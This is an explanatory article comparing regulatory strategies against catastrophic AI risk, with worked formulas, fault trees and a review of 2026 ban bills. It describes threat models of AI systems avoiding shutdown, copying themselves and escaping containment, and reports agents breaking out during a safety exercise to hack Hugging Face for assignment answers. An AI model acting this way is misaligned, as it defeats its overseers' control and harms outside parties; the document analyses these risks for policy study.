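# How to rank regulatory strategies against catastrophic risk from advanced AI: bans, coercion and engagement

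## The three kinds of strategy and the risk they address

Governments have three broad strategies for lowering the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. Bans forbid people to build or release certain systems, coercion forces developers and other states to take precautions, and engagement makes precautions attractive. Analysts disagree about which strategy deserves the most effort.

Advanced AI means systems that match or exceed the most capable of their time, including possible future systems that exceed human experts in most fields. A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths, lasting loss of human control, or worse. Writers use different thresholds, and *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), an early survey, uses ten million deaths.

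Such harm could come about through misuse, loss of control or conflict. In misuse, a person, group or government deliberately uses a capable system to cause harm, for instance to design weapons or plan a takeover. In loss of control, nobody intends the harm. Sotala and Yampolskiy relate the argument that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption. A system whose goals differ from its makers' would therefore have reason to gather resources, copy itself and avoid shutdown, even if it had no hostility to anyone. Conflict covers the wars that the technology might provoke. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the economist James Miller, who suggested that a state about to lose the race to human-level AI might think a nuclear first strike worth the retaliation.

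Rules could bind developers, chip suppliers, users or states. Developers are the obvious target, since they decide what to train and when to release it. Chip suppliers are one step upstream. *The AI regulator's toolbox*, a catalogue of policy instruments, describes chips that would stop working after a certain amount of use until their owner obtained a cryptographic key, which could depend on compliance with AI rules. Chips could also log key events in training, which would help with verification, or checking that another party is keeping to a rule or agreement. Users matter mainly because of the risk of misuse, and a government can reach some of them by requiring firms that rent out computing power to know their customers. States are the hardest to bind, because no authority stands above them. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, also lists universities, standard-setting bodies,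 international organisations and the public as actors with some influence.

The phrase "AI legislation" obscures most of these differences. According to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the legal research institute LawAI, US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects as far apart as deepfakes and rogue AI systems. Only three states had laws aimed at the most capable models by August 2026, according to ARI (2026), a US advocacy group.

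### Ban, coercion and engagement

A ban legally prohibits developing or deploying a class of AI systems. It may be permanent or temporary, and a moratorium is a ban that lasts until stated conditions are met. The clearest current example is the 2026 bills to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Italy's attempt to ban ChatGPT in spring 2023 was narrower.

Coercion means making those who refuse to comply worse off, through penalties, denial of goods or force. In August 2026 ARI reported that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models (the most capable of the day) on criteria it had not specified. Much coercion takes the more orderly form of binding rules. These are legal duties on developers, such as licences, audits and safety standards, that are backed by penalties but stop short of a ban. Under the European Union's AI Act,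 for example, providers of models with "systemic risk" must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that the strength of that duty depends entirely on what counts as a serious incident.

Engagement seeks safer conduct through rewards, cooperation, shared standards and voluntary commitments. Khan (2026) recounts in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI in early June 2026, one day before OpenAI published a proposal for a federal framework. The order includes a voluntary framework for evaluating models. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, the order retains some precaution, although the administration had otherwise rescinded safety requirements and resisted oversight.

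These strategies can be combined. Coercion is a way of enforcing any demand, including a ban, which has little force without a penalty. Voluntary promises can carry penalties too. A company that breaks a safety commitment it advertised may be punished under consumer-protection law for deceiving its customers, and a government can write the same commitment into a purchasing contract. The United States combined the strategies in the summer of 2026, with a voluntary framework in June and blocked releases by August. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model for testing presumably considered that the government might block the release anyway.

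For this reason it helps to place each policy instrument by what it demands and, separately, by what backs the demand.

| Instrument | What it demands | What backs it | Usual strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Do not build or release a stated class of system | Criminal punishment, closure, seizure | Ban |
| Licence | Obtain permission first, then keep to its conditions | Loss of permission; penalties for acting without it | Coercion; a ban in effect if the regulator grants none |
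| Audit | Let an outsider inspect systems and records | A statute, a contract or only a promise | Coercion or engagement |
| Fine | Nothing by itself; it puts a price on breaking another rule | The state's power to collect | Coercion |
| Liability | Pay for harm that results; the choice of precautions stays with the developer | Lawsuits by injured parties | Coercion |
| Export control | Do not sell named goods to named buyers | Penalties for the seller; the buyer goes without | Coercion |
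| Subsidy | Do the safety work that the money is for | Payment, and the threat of ending it | Engagement |
| Safe harbour | Meet a stated standard or act in good faith | Protection from lawsuits or prosecution | Engagement |
| Voluntary standard | Follow a shared practice | Reputation; customers' and partners' expectations | Engagement |

Several of these instruments achieve little alone. A safe harbour attracts nobody unless liability or prosecution is a real threat, so this form of engagement depends on coercion elsewhere. Real proposals combine instruments. Under ARI's proposed scheme, for example, the government sets binding standards on a fixed cycle, accredits and supervises private verifiers, penalises developers who fall short, and can issue emergency orders that a court promptly reviews.

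Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, and the doctoral candidate Adi Rao classify regulatory strategies differently. In Brookings' *How to systemically think about AI regulation*, a commentary from late 2023, they advise lawmakers to define the problem, check which existing rules cover it, pick a tool and then choose an organisation to apply it. They list five tools: a total ban, taxes and punishments, "blueprint manipulation", information revelation and voluntary rules. Blueprint manipulation outlaws a feature but leaves the product legal. Their example, which HealthExec's *A modest proposal to rally AI regulators around a simple game plan* quotes from a longer Cornell report, is the ban on bump stocks, accessories that let a semi-automatic gun simulate automatic fire. An AI version might forbid collecting certain sensitive data. Information revelation compels producers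 to disclose risks, as drug makers must.

Unlike the threefold division, their list separates a ban on a component from a ban on a whole technology, and the two bans differ greatly in what developers must give up. But its "taxes and punishments" category mixes coercion with engagement, because it also includes subsidies and grants.

Kreps and Rao consider all-out bans futile and fines pointless for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, because it was already spreading quickly and digital borders are porous. Their argument is persuasive for systems in wide circulation, but less so for a system that does not exist yet, because some company must first train it on a large stock of chips and then choose to release it. The blocked releases of 2026 suggest that a government can at least hold back a model developed by a company within its reach. That power may not extend to foreign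 developers, and Kreps and Rao warn that a total ban might drive firms to friendlier jurisdictions.

### Where the comparison came from

Researchers were comparing these options before any of these laws existed. The survey first appeared as Sotala and Yampolskiy (2013), a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and a physics journal published a revised version. It covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of domains. Sotala and Yampolskiy separated proposals for designing safer systems from "societal" proposals, sorted the societal ones into five groups, and gave a verdict on each.

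They first considered doing nothing, which they argued makes sense only for someone confident that AGI is very remote, that it carries no major risk, that no useful work is possible yet, or that human extinction would not matter. They rejected all four positions. On the first, they observed that experts disagreed widely and had a poor record of prediction, so no one can be confident that AGI is either far away or near. They also noted that people think the asteroid threat is worth studying, even though a high estimate of one civilisation-threatening impact per hundred thousand years puts the chance below 0.1 percent per century.

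The second group of strategies would integrate AGIs into society. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a legal order that both humans and machines would have an interest in upholding, so that humans could keep their property much as retired people do. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that machines would continue to find humans worth trading with. They cited Britain's working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924, after engines had made them uneconomic. Integration would also need strong enforcement, which ultimately only AGIs that were already safe could provide. They concluded that effort should go into making safe AGI.

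The third group, regulation of research, covered review boards with the power to restrict or forbid projects, a treaty under which states would suspend research when experts judged it dangerous, and international surveillance. It also covered public funding for safety research, which some of its advocates wanted in place of regulation. The group therefore contains both coercion and engagement. Regulation faced serious obstacles. One uncooperative country could be enough for catastrophe, the first country to succeed would gain a large military and economic advantage, nobody could say exactly where AGI begins, and rules that developers privately despised might achieve little. Sotala and Yampolskiy were still "generally supportive" of regulation, because states had brought many technologies under international rules and an arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes.

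They cautiously welcomed the fourth group, which would enhance human abilities, chiefly by copying human minds into computers. This might provide more time, though AGIs would probably overtake the copies eventually.

Sotala and Yampolskiy put giving up AGI last and did not consider it viable. Advocates of relinquishment had cited China's withdrawal from seafaring in the 1400s, Japan's abandonment of firearms in the 1600s, and Western decisions against the pesticide DDT and against CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that China now has a navy, that Japan fought in the Second World War, and that DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes while AGI probably has none. They knew of no general-purpose technology that humanity had given up for good.

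Together these verdicts form an early ranking in which funding safety research is the primary solution, regulation is worth supporting but may be infeasible, and relinquishment is rejected. Sotala and Yampolskiy argued against relinquishment almost entirely on feasibility, and did not claim that the danger would remain if everyone obeyed a ban. Their historical point is also about giving up a technology permanently, so it mostly doesn't apply to a moratorium, although one of the proposals they reviewed was for a ban lasting only until solutions were ready.

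Part of the ranking relied on the view that AGI regulation was unlikely in the near future because mainstream academics did not take the threat seriously. That part is out of date, since governments have begun to regulate. Whether regulators could detect and control AGI development is still an open question. Some of the surveyed writers held that AGI would need far less infrastructure than nuclear weapons and would be easy to hide. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen pointed instead to the small number of expensive chip factories, which a regulator could find and control. Later proposals for a compute threshold follow similar reasoning. They would apply a rule or ban once the number of computing operations used to train a model passes a set limit. How well such controls can work matters for both bans and binding rules.

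### The analogy with hacking, viruses and spam

Six years after the survey's journal publication, its second author was more pessimistic about law. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) replies to people who dismiss worry about AI, some of whom expect regulation to prevent any problem. It argues that legislation against hacking, computer viruses and spam has performed so poorly that it seems unreasonable to rely on such measures against AI risk. A longer survey with the same main title, by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), repeats the comparison but grants that regulation and self-policing may work when there is a compelling reason for them.

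In its original context, the argument is a reason not to rely on regulation alone, which is compatible with the earlier survey's support for regulation. Anyone using it to rank regulation low would also have to show that the laws against computer abuse achieved little, and that advanced AI resembles computer abuse in the ways that made those laws fail.

Nobody can observe how much spam and hacking there would have been without the laws, so the fact that both persist does not establish the first claim. Enforcement of the Convention on Cybercrime, an international treaty, did reduce distributed denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic that knock a website offline) by at least 11.8 percent between 2004 and 2008. This success was modest, and some attacks moved elsewhere. It also depended on states working together, since countries that enforced the treaty but opted out of its international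 cooperation saw no similar benefit.

The second claim is weaker still for the training of frontier models. Spammers and virus writers are numerous, anonymous and cheap to equip, whereas a frontier developer is a company with a known address, employees and a large stock of chips. Even spammers depended on a handful of banks, which processed the payments for 95 percent of the drugs, replica goods and software that spam advertised, so pressure on those banks could reach sellers whom the police could not find. Chip factories may offer regulators of AI similar leverage. The comparison with virus writers fits better once a developer publishes a model's files, because anyone can then copy them and the people a law must reach are just as scattered.

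The comparison with spam makes AI regulation look too promising in one respect. A spam law that stops nine messages in ten is a success, but stopping nine dangerous AI projects in ten may not be, if the tenth is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Laws against hacking have also done some harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on security threats from AI, records the criticism that two US statutes, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, exposed security researchers to legal risk, leaving some systems less secure. A safe harbour for people who test AI systems in good faith is meant to address this problem, which is a reason to examine how a law is drafted before rejecting the whole category.

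*Radical Optionality*, a 2026 paper on approaches to AI regulation, describes a different precedent in the free-market complaint about nuclear energy. According to this complaint, rules arguably made power plants so expensive that hundreds of thousands of people died early from air pollution that nuclear power would have avoided. If that account is right, regulation failed because it restrained the industry too much. Nuclear plants are few, costly and hard to hide, and in those respects training a frontier model is more like running a nuclear plant than sending spam.

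## The criteria and how they combine into a ranking

If the complaint about nuclear power is right, a rule can be obeyed, achieve its aim and still do more harm than good. A ranking of strategies therefore has to weigh several criteria, and rankings often conflict because one analyst leaves out a criterion that another counts heavily. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that no such evaluation can be neutral about values, since its designers must choose what to measure and how much weight to give each part. They ask designers to state those choices openly so that others can dispute them.

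### The criteria

Effectiveness is how much a strategy would reduce the risk if governments adopted it and everyone obeyed. Nobody can observe this directly for a catastrophe that has not happened, and two recent scorecards for AI policy measure something else. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the official policies of seven countries and the European Union. It ties every score to a provision in the text and does not estimate enforcement or results. Carvão and colleagues score how strongly a bill emphasises each of five goals, including safety and antitrust. A policy could score very well on either scale without reducing the chance of catastrophe.

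Feasibility has two parts, adoption and compliance. For adoption, an analyst can start from a base rate. US state legislatures enacted roughly one in eight AI bills introduced in 2025, and a ban would presumably be less likely to pass. According to *Radical Optionality*, an international treaty against frontier development has "no realistic chance" of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe. Other analysts ask panels of experts to rate feasibility. These estimates can go out of date quickly, because an election or a serious accident may change what a legislature will pass.

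Compliance is how far developers and states obey a measure once it is in force. LawAI suggests asking whether anyone can observe compliance, which agency will enforce the rule, and whether the consequences are enough to deter. It is easy to check whether a developer submitted a model for review, but hard to check whether its internal safety practices match its public promises. The certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, so spending on monitoring may improve compliance more than raising fines.

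The benefits that people forgo under a strategy count against it, and some of those benefits are lives saved. *Rules for Robots* (Broughel, 2023), a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, gives the example of golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by as much as ten years. With advanced AI, the forgone benefits could be much larger. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites Jones's earlier finding that if AI raised economic growth to 10 percent a year and also reduced mortality, it could be worth accepting a fairly large one-time risk that AI kills everyone. Anyone who expects AI to cure many diseases will therefore count a large loss against a long ban, even if the ban works perfectly.

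Backfire is an increase in risk that the strategy itself causes. Broughel worries that a pause or ban would stop well-intentioned developers while rogue states and criminal groups continued and gained an advantage. Carvão and colleagues note that strict rules can also lead firms to design around them in ways that preserve the risk and make it harder to see. They also describe the economist George Stigler's argument that regulation often ends up serving the regulated industry, because a few large firms each have much more at stake in the details than any individual consumer.

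Concentrated power deserves separate attention as a form of backfire because it can arise even when everyone obeys the rules. According to LawAI, keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands often means centralising control, and Broughel counts a global totalitarian regime as an existential threat. Having fewer developers makes them easier for a regulator to watch, but an error by a dominant company does more damage, and a few rich companies may gain enough influence to weaken the regulator.

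Reversibility matters because governments have to act on guesses. Carvão and colleagues describe the Collingridge dilemma (1980), in which a government can steer a technology early on but does not yet know what it will do, and by the time the effects are clear the technology is entrenched. LawAI considers prevention more valuable when nobody can undo the harm, but warns that prevention requires predictions and can easily cover too much. A measure has option value if it keeps later choices open. *Radical Optionality* points out that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect, so rules can close off choices. Having no rules can also close them off, for instance when a developer publishes the files of a dangerous model and no government can withdraw them.

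### Four kinds of failure

A strategy can fail because governments never adopt it, because developers or states disobey it, because it has little effect even if everyone obeys, or because it backfires. Someone who says a ban on advanced AI "won't work" could mean that no parliament will pass it, that some countries will ignore it, that dangerous systems will emerge from research it does not cover, or that it will hand the lead to the least careful developer. Evidence for one of these claims is usually weak evidence for the others. Sotala and Yampolskiy's case against relinquishing AGI, for example, was almost entirely about whether people would adopt the policy and keep to it.

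When people obey a rule that has little effect, the problem is easy to overlook because the enforcement statistics look good. This can happen when legislators regulate a technology that is about to change. According to *Radical Optionality*, the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 dealt with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it.

Fixing one failure may cause another. Sponsors who weaken a bill make it more likely to pass but usually less effective. Disobedience can also lead to backfire. LawAI warns that a rule nobody can enforce may be worse than no rule, because it creates an illusion of oversight or burdens only the developers who comply.

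### A worked example

One line of arithmetic can combine the criteria that concern risk. The formula is this reference's own illustration, and the values for each strategy are invented to show how it works:

expected reduction = a × (R × c × e − b)

Here a is the probability of adoption and R is the baseline risk, the chance of catastrophe without the strategy. Compliance, c, runs from 0 to 1. Effectiveness, e, is the share of the risk that full compliance would remove, and b is the risk that the strategy adds. R, b and the result are in percentage points. The probability of adoption multiplies everything else because a law that isn't passed neither removes nor adds risk.

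In a survey that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI among more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. This example uses 10 percent for R and, for now, zero for b. A ban with compliance of 0.6 and effectiveness of 0.8 would then reduce the risk by 10 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 4.8 percentage points, once enacted. With a 5 percent chance of adoption, the expected reduction is 0.24 points.

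| Strategy | a | c | e | Expected reduction (points) | Reduction once enacted (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 4.8 |
| Binding rules | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.84 | 2.1 |
| Engagement | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

Binding rules rank first on expected reduction, and the ban ranks last. For a legislator who could enact any of the three, a is 1 in every row and the ban ranks first by a wide margin. These rankings are for different questions, so an adviser who puts binding rules first and a philosopher who puts the ban first may not disagree about AI.

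The ban ties with binding rules when its probability of adoption reaches 0.175, because 0.175 × 4.8 is 0.84, the score for binding rules. That probability is a little higher than the one-in-eight adoption rate of state AI bills. For a legislator who can enact either, the ban loses its lead if it adds 2.7 points of risk, the difference between 4.8 and 2.1. Someone who thinks a ban would make a reckless foreign project much more likely could plausibly believe it adds that much.

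Campaigners also have to consider how much their effort would change the probability of adoption. Raising the ban's chances from 5 to 10 percent would add 0.24 points, while raising the chances of binding rules from 40 to 50 percent would add 0.21. A campaign for an unlikely law can be worthwhile if it raises the odds enough, though it may use up political support that a more modest bill needs.

Without backfire, the baseline risk R doesn't affect the order of the strategies, because it multiplies every row equally. Two people who put the risk at 2 and 50 percent should then rank the strategies identically if they agree about everything else. With backfire, the order can depend on R. Suppose that an enacted ban adds one point of risk whatever the baseline. At a baseline of 10 percent, the ban still lowers risk by 3.8 points on balance, compared with 2.1 for binding rules. At 2 percent, the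 ban raises risk slightly, while binding rules lower it by 0.42 points. Binding rules rank higher when the baseline is below about 3.7 percent, so people who consider AI risk small have a good reason to pay more attention to how a ban might go wrong.

The formula leaves out money and lost benefits, so it is a form of what Broughel calls risk-risk analysis, which compares the risks a policy reduces with the risks it increases. The same paper lists two alternatives, cost-benefit analysis and cost-effectiveness analysis. Cost-benefit analysis converts every effect into money. Cost-effectiveness analysis takes the goal as given and compares the cost of each unit of progress toward it, which can make sense for existential risks. The enacted ban removes about 2.3 times as much risk as binding rules, so it would rank below them on cost-effectiveness if it cost more than about 2.3 times as much.

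### When one defector is enough

The formula uses average compliance, which is accurate if each developer is responsible for its own share of the risk but misleading if a single defector can cause the whole catastrophe. *Radical Optionality* says that a proposed US reporting rule would have covered about five developers. If a rule binds five developers and each independently has a 90 percent chance of complying, 4.5 comply on average, but the chance that all five comply is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent. To raise that to 90 percent, each developer would need about a 98 percent chance of complying.

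Real developers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. If all five would defect in the same circumstances, such as when a rival abroad pulls ahead, the chance of full compliance stays at 90 percent. If their lapses never coincide, it drops to 50 percent. Full compliance is therefore harder to get from five developers with separate reasons to cheat than from five that respond to the same pressure.

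In the worked example, this reasoning nearly erases the ban's advantage. Suppose each strategy applies to five developers, each compliance figure is the probability that a single developer obeys, and a strategy achieves nothing unless all five obey. The probability that all five obey is then 8 percent for the ban, 17 percent for binding rules and 3 percent for engagement. Once enacted, the strategies reduce risk by 0.62, 0.50 and 0.03 points. This is too pessimistic for most situations, since a lone defector might not succeed, and the others' restraint may leave it with fewer ideas to copy and less reason to hurry. Realistic cases lie between this calculation and the simple average.

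### Tracing a measure through a fault tree

A single effectiveness score doesn't show how a measure would prevent anything. Fault trees, which engineers use to study the safety of nuclear plants, can show this. A fault tree is a diagram with the accident at the top and the events that could combine to cause it branching out below. An AND gate means that every event beneath it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. The five developers' possible defections fell under an OR gate, because one defection was enough.

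Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for disasters in which a superintelligence seizes control. Their model, ASI-PATH, concerns AI that begins as a "seed" and improves itself repeatedly, a process they call takeoff. Catastrophe requires all six of these conditions:

1. Repeated self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
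2. Humans build a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, and the AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
4. Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum then match possible measures to the events each could influence. Review boards that can stop or defund projects affect whether a seed AI is built, and also whether it is contained, because a board could require containment. Encouraging safety research affects attempts to make the AI's goals safe. By the same logic, a ban would mainly affect whether anyone builds a seed AI, while binding rules could affect both construction and containment.

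Because the AND gate requires every condition to hold, a measure that halves the probability of one condition and leaves the others unchanged also halves the probability of catastrophe. If a second measure halves the probability of another condition, a quarter of the original risk remains. The effects of measures that act on different conditions therefore multiply, which a ranking obscures by presenting the measures as alternatives.

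Blocking one input reduces risk less at an OR gate than at an AND gate, because any other input can still produce the outcome. The tree contains several routes to a seed AI, including new designs and a digital copy of a human brain. Suppose, for illustration, that there are three independent routes, each with a 20 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 49 percent, and a ban that completely closed one route would reduce it only to 36 percent. Barrett and Baum therefore allow review boards to have different effects on different routes. Boards might work well against a design that needs a large dedicated project, but badly against an AI that emerges from networks already in use.

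The tree can also help show where a strategy could backfire. Some researchers suggest that an earlier seed AI would take off more slowly, because its hardware and software would be weaker, and a slow takeoff is easier to contain. But building it earlier would also leave less time to learn how to make its goals safe. A ban that delayed the first seed AI by ten years might therefore make safe goals more likely and containment less likely, and its net effect would depend on which change was larger.

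Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they considered the values too uncertain. They were also unsure about some of the gates. Safety measures built in before takeoff and measures taken during takeoff might each suffice alone, or safety might require both. If each set independently has a 50 percent chance of failing, the overall chance of failure is 25 percent if either set suffices and 75 percent if both are needed. Better probability estimates would not resolve this uncertainty about what safety requires. The model also leaves out misuse and war, so a measure that looks weak in ASI-PATH could still be valuable against those dangers.

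### Expected value, worst cases and open options

An expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Many people hesitate to rely on it when the probabilities are guesses and one outcome is irreversible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds scenarios in which humans lose control only weakly plausible, yet concludes that governance "cannot solely rest on probabilistic risk assessment", because information is incomplete and the possible harm is lopsided.

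An invented case shows how the main alternatives differ. A government must decide about a new class of AI system. Permitting it brings a benefit of 1 if the system is safe and a loss of 20 if it is dangerous. A permanent ban brings neither. A pause brings a loss of 0.2 but reveals whether the system is safe, and the government then permits the system only if it is safe.

| Choice | If safe | If dangerous | Expected value at 10% danger | Expected value at 0.1% danger |
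|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit now | 1 | −20 | −1.1 | 0.98 |
| Ban permanently | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause and learn | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

A worst-case rule picks the choice whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that is the permanent ban, even if the chance of danger is one in a billion. Expected value favours the pause if that chance is 10 percent and permission if it is 0.1 percent, and the two tie at 1 percent. Some writers instead rank the outcomes to avoid and choose whatever best prevents the worst one.

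The pause does well at 10 percent because of its option value, which depends entirely on the assumptions that the government will learn something during the pause and can end it afterwards. If the government learns nothing, it faces the same gamble later and has lost 0.2 by waiting, and if it can never lift the pause, it has imposed a permanent ban.

The worst-case rule works only if the ban has no terrible outcome of its own. If a ban might let a malicious group build the system first, both permission and prohibition could end in catastrophe, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. Broughel similarly calls the precautionary principle ("better safe than sorry") incoherent because precautions carry risks too. *Radical Optionality* argues that powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so anyone who treats the possible harm as infinite should consider treating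 the possible benefit the same way. The European Union uses a milder version of the precautionary principle that counts the costs of both regulating and failing to regulate, so it is close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Even people whose priority is keeping options open can disagree about policy. *Radical Optionality* advises governments to avoid heavy restrictions for now and to spend almost without limit on expertise, information and legal powers, so that they can regulate competently if the need becomes clear. It assumes that AI as significant as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years and that suitable institutions take years to build. An advocate of a moratorium can accept both assumptions and still object that preparation alone doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous system before the institutions are ready. The two sides disagree about whether a government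 is more likely to lose the option to develop AI after a ban or the option to restrain it after a period of freedom.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Some people resist precaution because they suspect that arguments about extinction can justify anything. Broughel calls the problem "Pascal's mugging", after a puzzle in which a stranger demands money and threatens a harm so large that paying seems worthwhile even if the threat is almost certainly empty. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths. Counting a quadrillion future people who would never live raises the figure to about a million, and a government could then justify spending enormous sums to remove a danger that is almost certainly imaginary.

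*Rules for Robots* proposes putting less weight on cost-benefit calculations in these cases and requiring evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work. Broughel also compares prevention with resilience, a strategy of relying on markets and growing wealth to cope with whatever happens. In a table of eight scenarios, resilience comes out ahead in four and prevention is never unambiguously better. That count is weak support for making resilience the default, because it ignores how likely each scenario is and how much is at stake in it. The paper concedes that strict oversight can make sense when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and that legal limits would be reasonable on software that was likely to make dangerous pathogens easy to produce.

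The main reply, from Shulman and Thornley in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, accepts much of the objection but disputes whether it applies. They agree that an argument from the value of countless future generations goes too far, because it would have governments demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in risk. They argue that the interests of people alive today are enough. They combine published estimates for the next hundred years (10 percent for an AI catastrophe, 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war and 3 percent for engineered pandemics) into a total of at least 17 percent, or about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is spread evenly. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion of nine billion people, so an American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is about 1 percent, roughly ten times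 the chance of dying in a car accident.

If that is right, the probability of catastrophe is far too high for this to be a case of Pascal's mugging. But the figures are judgments, and Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three. Their reply makes the dispute more useful, because the parties now have to argue about whether the risk is closer to one in a hundred or one in a million.

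Jones prices a risk of that size using the value US agencies put on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. How much a country should spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In a rough version of the calculation, the risk is 1 percent, spending 1 percent more on safety lowers it by 0.01 percent of its current level, and the rest of a person's life is worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying 0.01, 0.01 and 180 gives safety spending of 1.8 percent of consumption.

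The full model, in which spending can remove only half of the risk, gives a much higher 15.8 percent of GDP on its central assumptions. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified without placing any value on future generations. The justified amount can also be zero, when the risk is low and the available measures are ineffective. A rough approximation in the paper implies that, with the other central assumptions unchanged, no spending is justified below a risk of about a third of 1 percent. A one-in-a-billion risk would therefore get no money, so this kind of cost-benefit analysis does not lead to Pascal's mugging.

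Jones assumes that AI will arrive and asks only how much to spend on making it safer, so the result does not rank the strategies, but it does indicate what critics of a ban would have to argue. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the 2.7 points by which the enacted ban beats binding rules in the worked example would be worth about $270,000 per person, or more than three years of output. Critics could argue that the lost benefits of AI are worth more than that, or that a compliance of 0.6 and an effectiveness of 0.8 are far too high. Broughel's demand for evidence that a solution would work applies directly to those two numbers, which nobody has been able to measure.

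## How a ban on advanced AI would work and where it could break

Compliance and effectiveness both depend on how a ban is implemented. A ban needs a definition of the forbidden system, a measurable trigger, and ways to locate chips, monitor training, restrict research that would make the trigger ineffective, and punish breaches. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) address all of these in a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published the first version of Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey.

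Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but they admit that the political will does not exist.

### Why advocates want to act before training

The main argument for a ban is that a training run is much easier to police than a finished model. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 of the processors called GPUs, but a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it. The paper puts the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, at about one terabyte for the best openly published models, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. Developers also make many copies during training,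 because they save the weights repeatedly and spread them across many chips. Nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted.

A government that acts before a dangerous model is trained has to watch a limited number of large data centers. If it waits until the model exists, it may have to watch every small cluster that could run it.

Researchers cannot reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, so Scher and colleagues want limits set well below the point where danger seems likely. They consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

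The campaign group ControlAI makes a similar argument. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026), one of its leaders, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". There had been one that summer when, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, which is a reason to doubt that developers can rely on monitoring a dangerous system after building it.

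The argument about copying is persuasive even to someone who puts the risk far below 10 percent. A government can stop a dangerous system most easily before training begins, but whether it should depends on the size of the risk and what would be lost under a ban.

### The American and British bills

In September 2026 legislators in both countries proposed to ban superintelligence. The American sponsors are Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas. Their one-page summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a broad range of fields or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

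The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy such a system. It would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level federal regulator is running and has clear rules and review processes. The regulator would have the power to monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban or the pause could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face dissolution, or the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors say the prison term is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

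They also present the ban as a way to make companies keep their promises. A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards.

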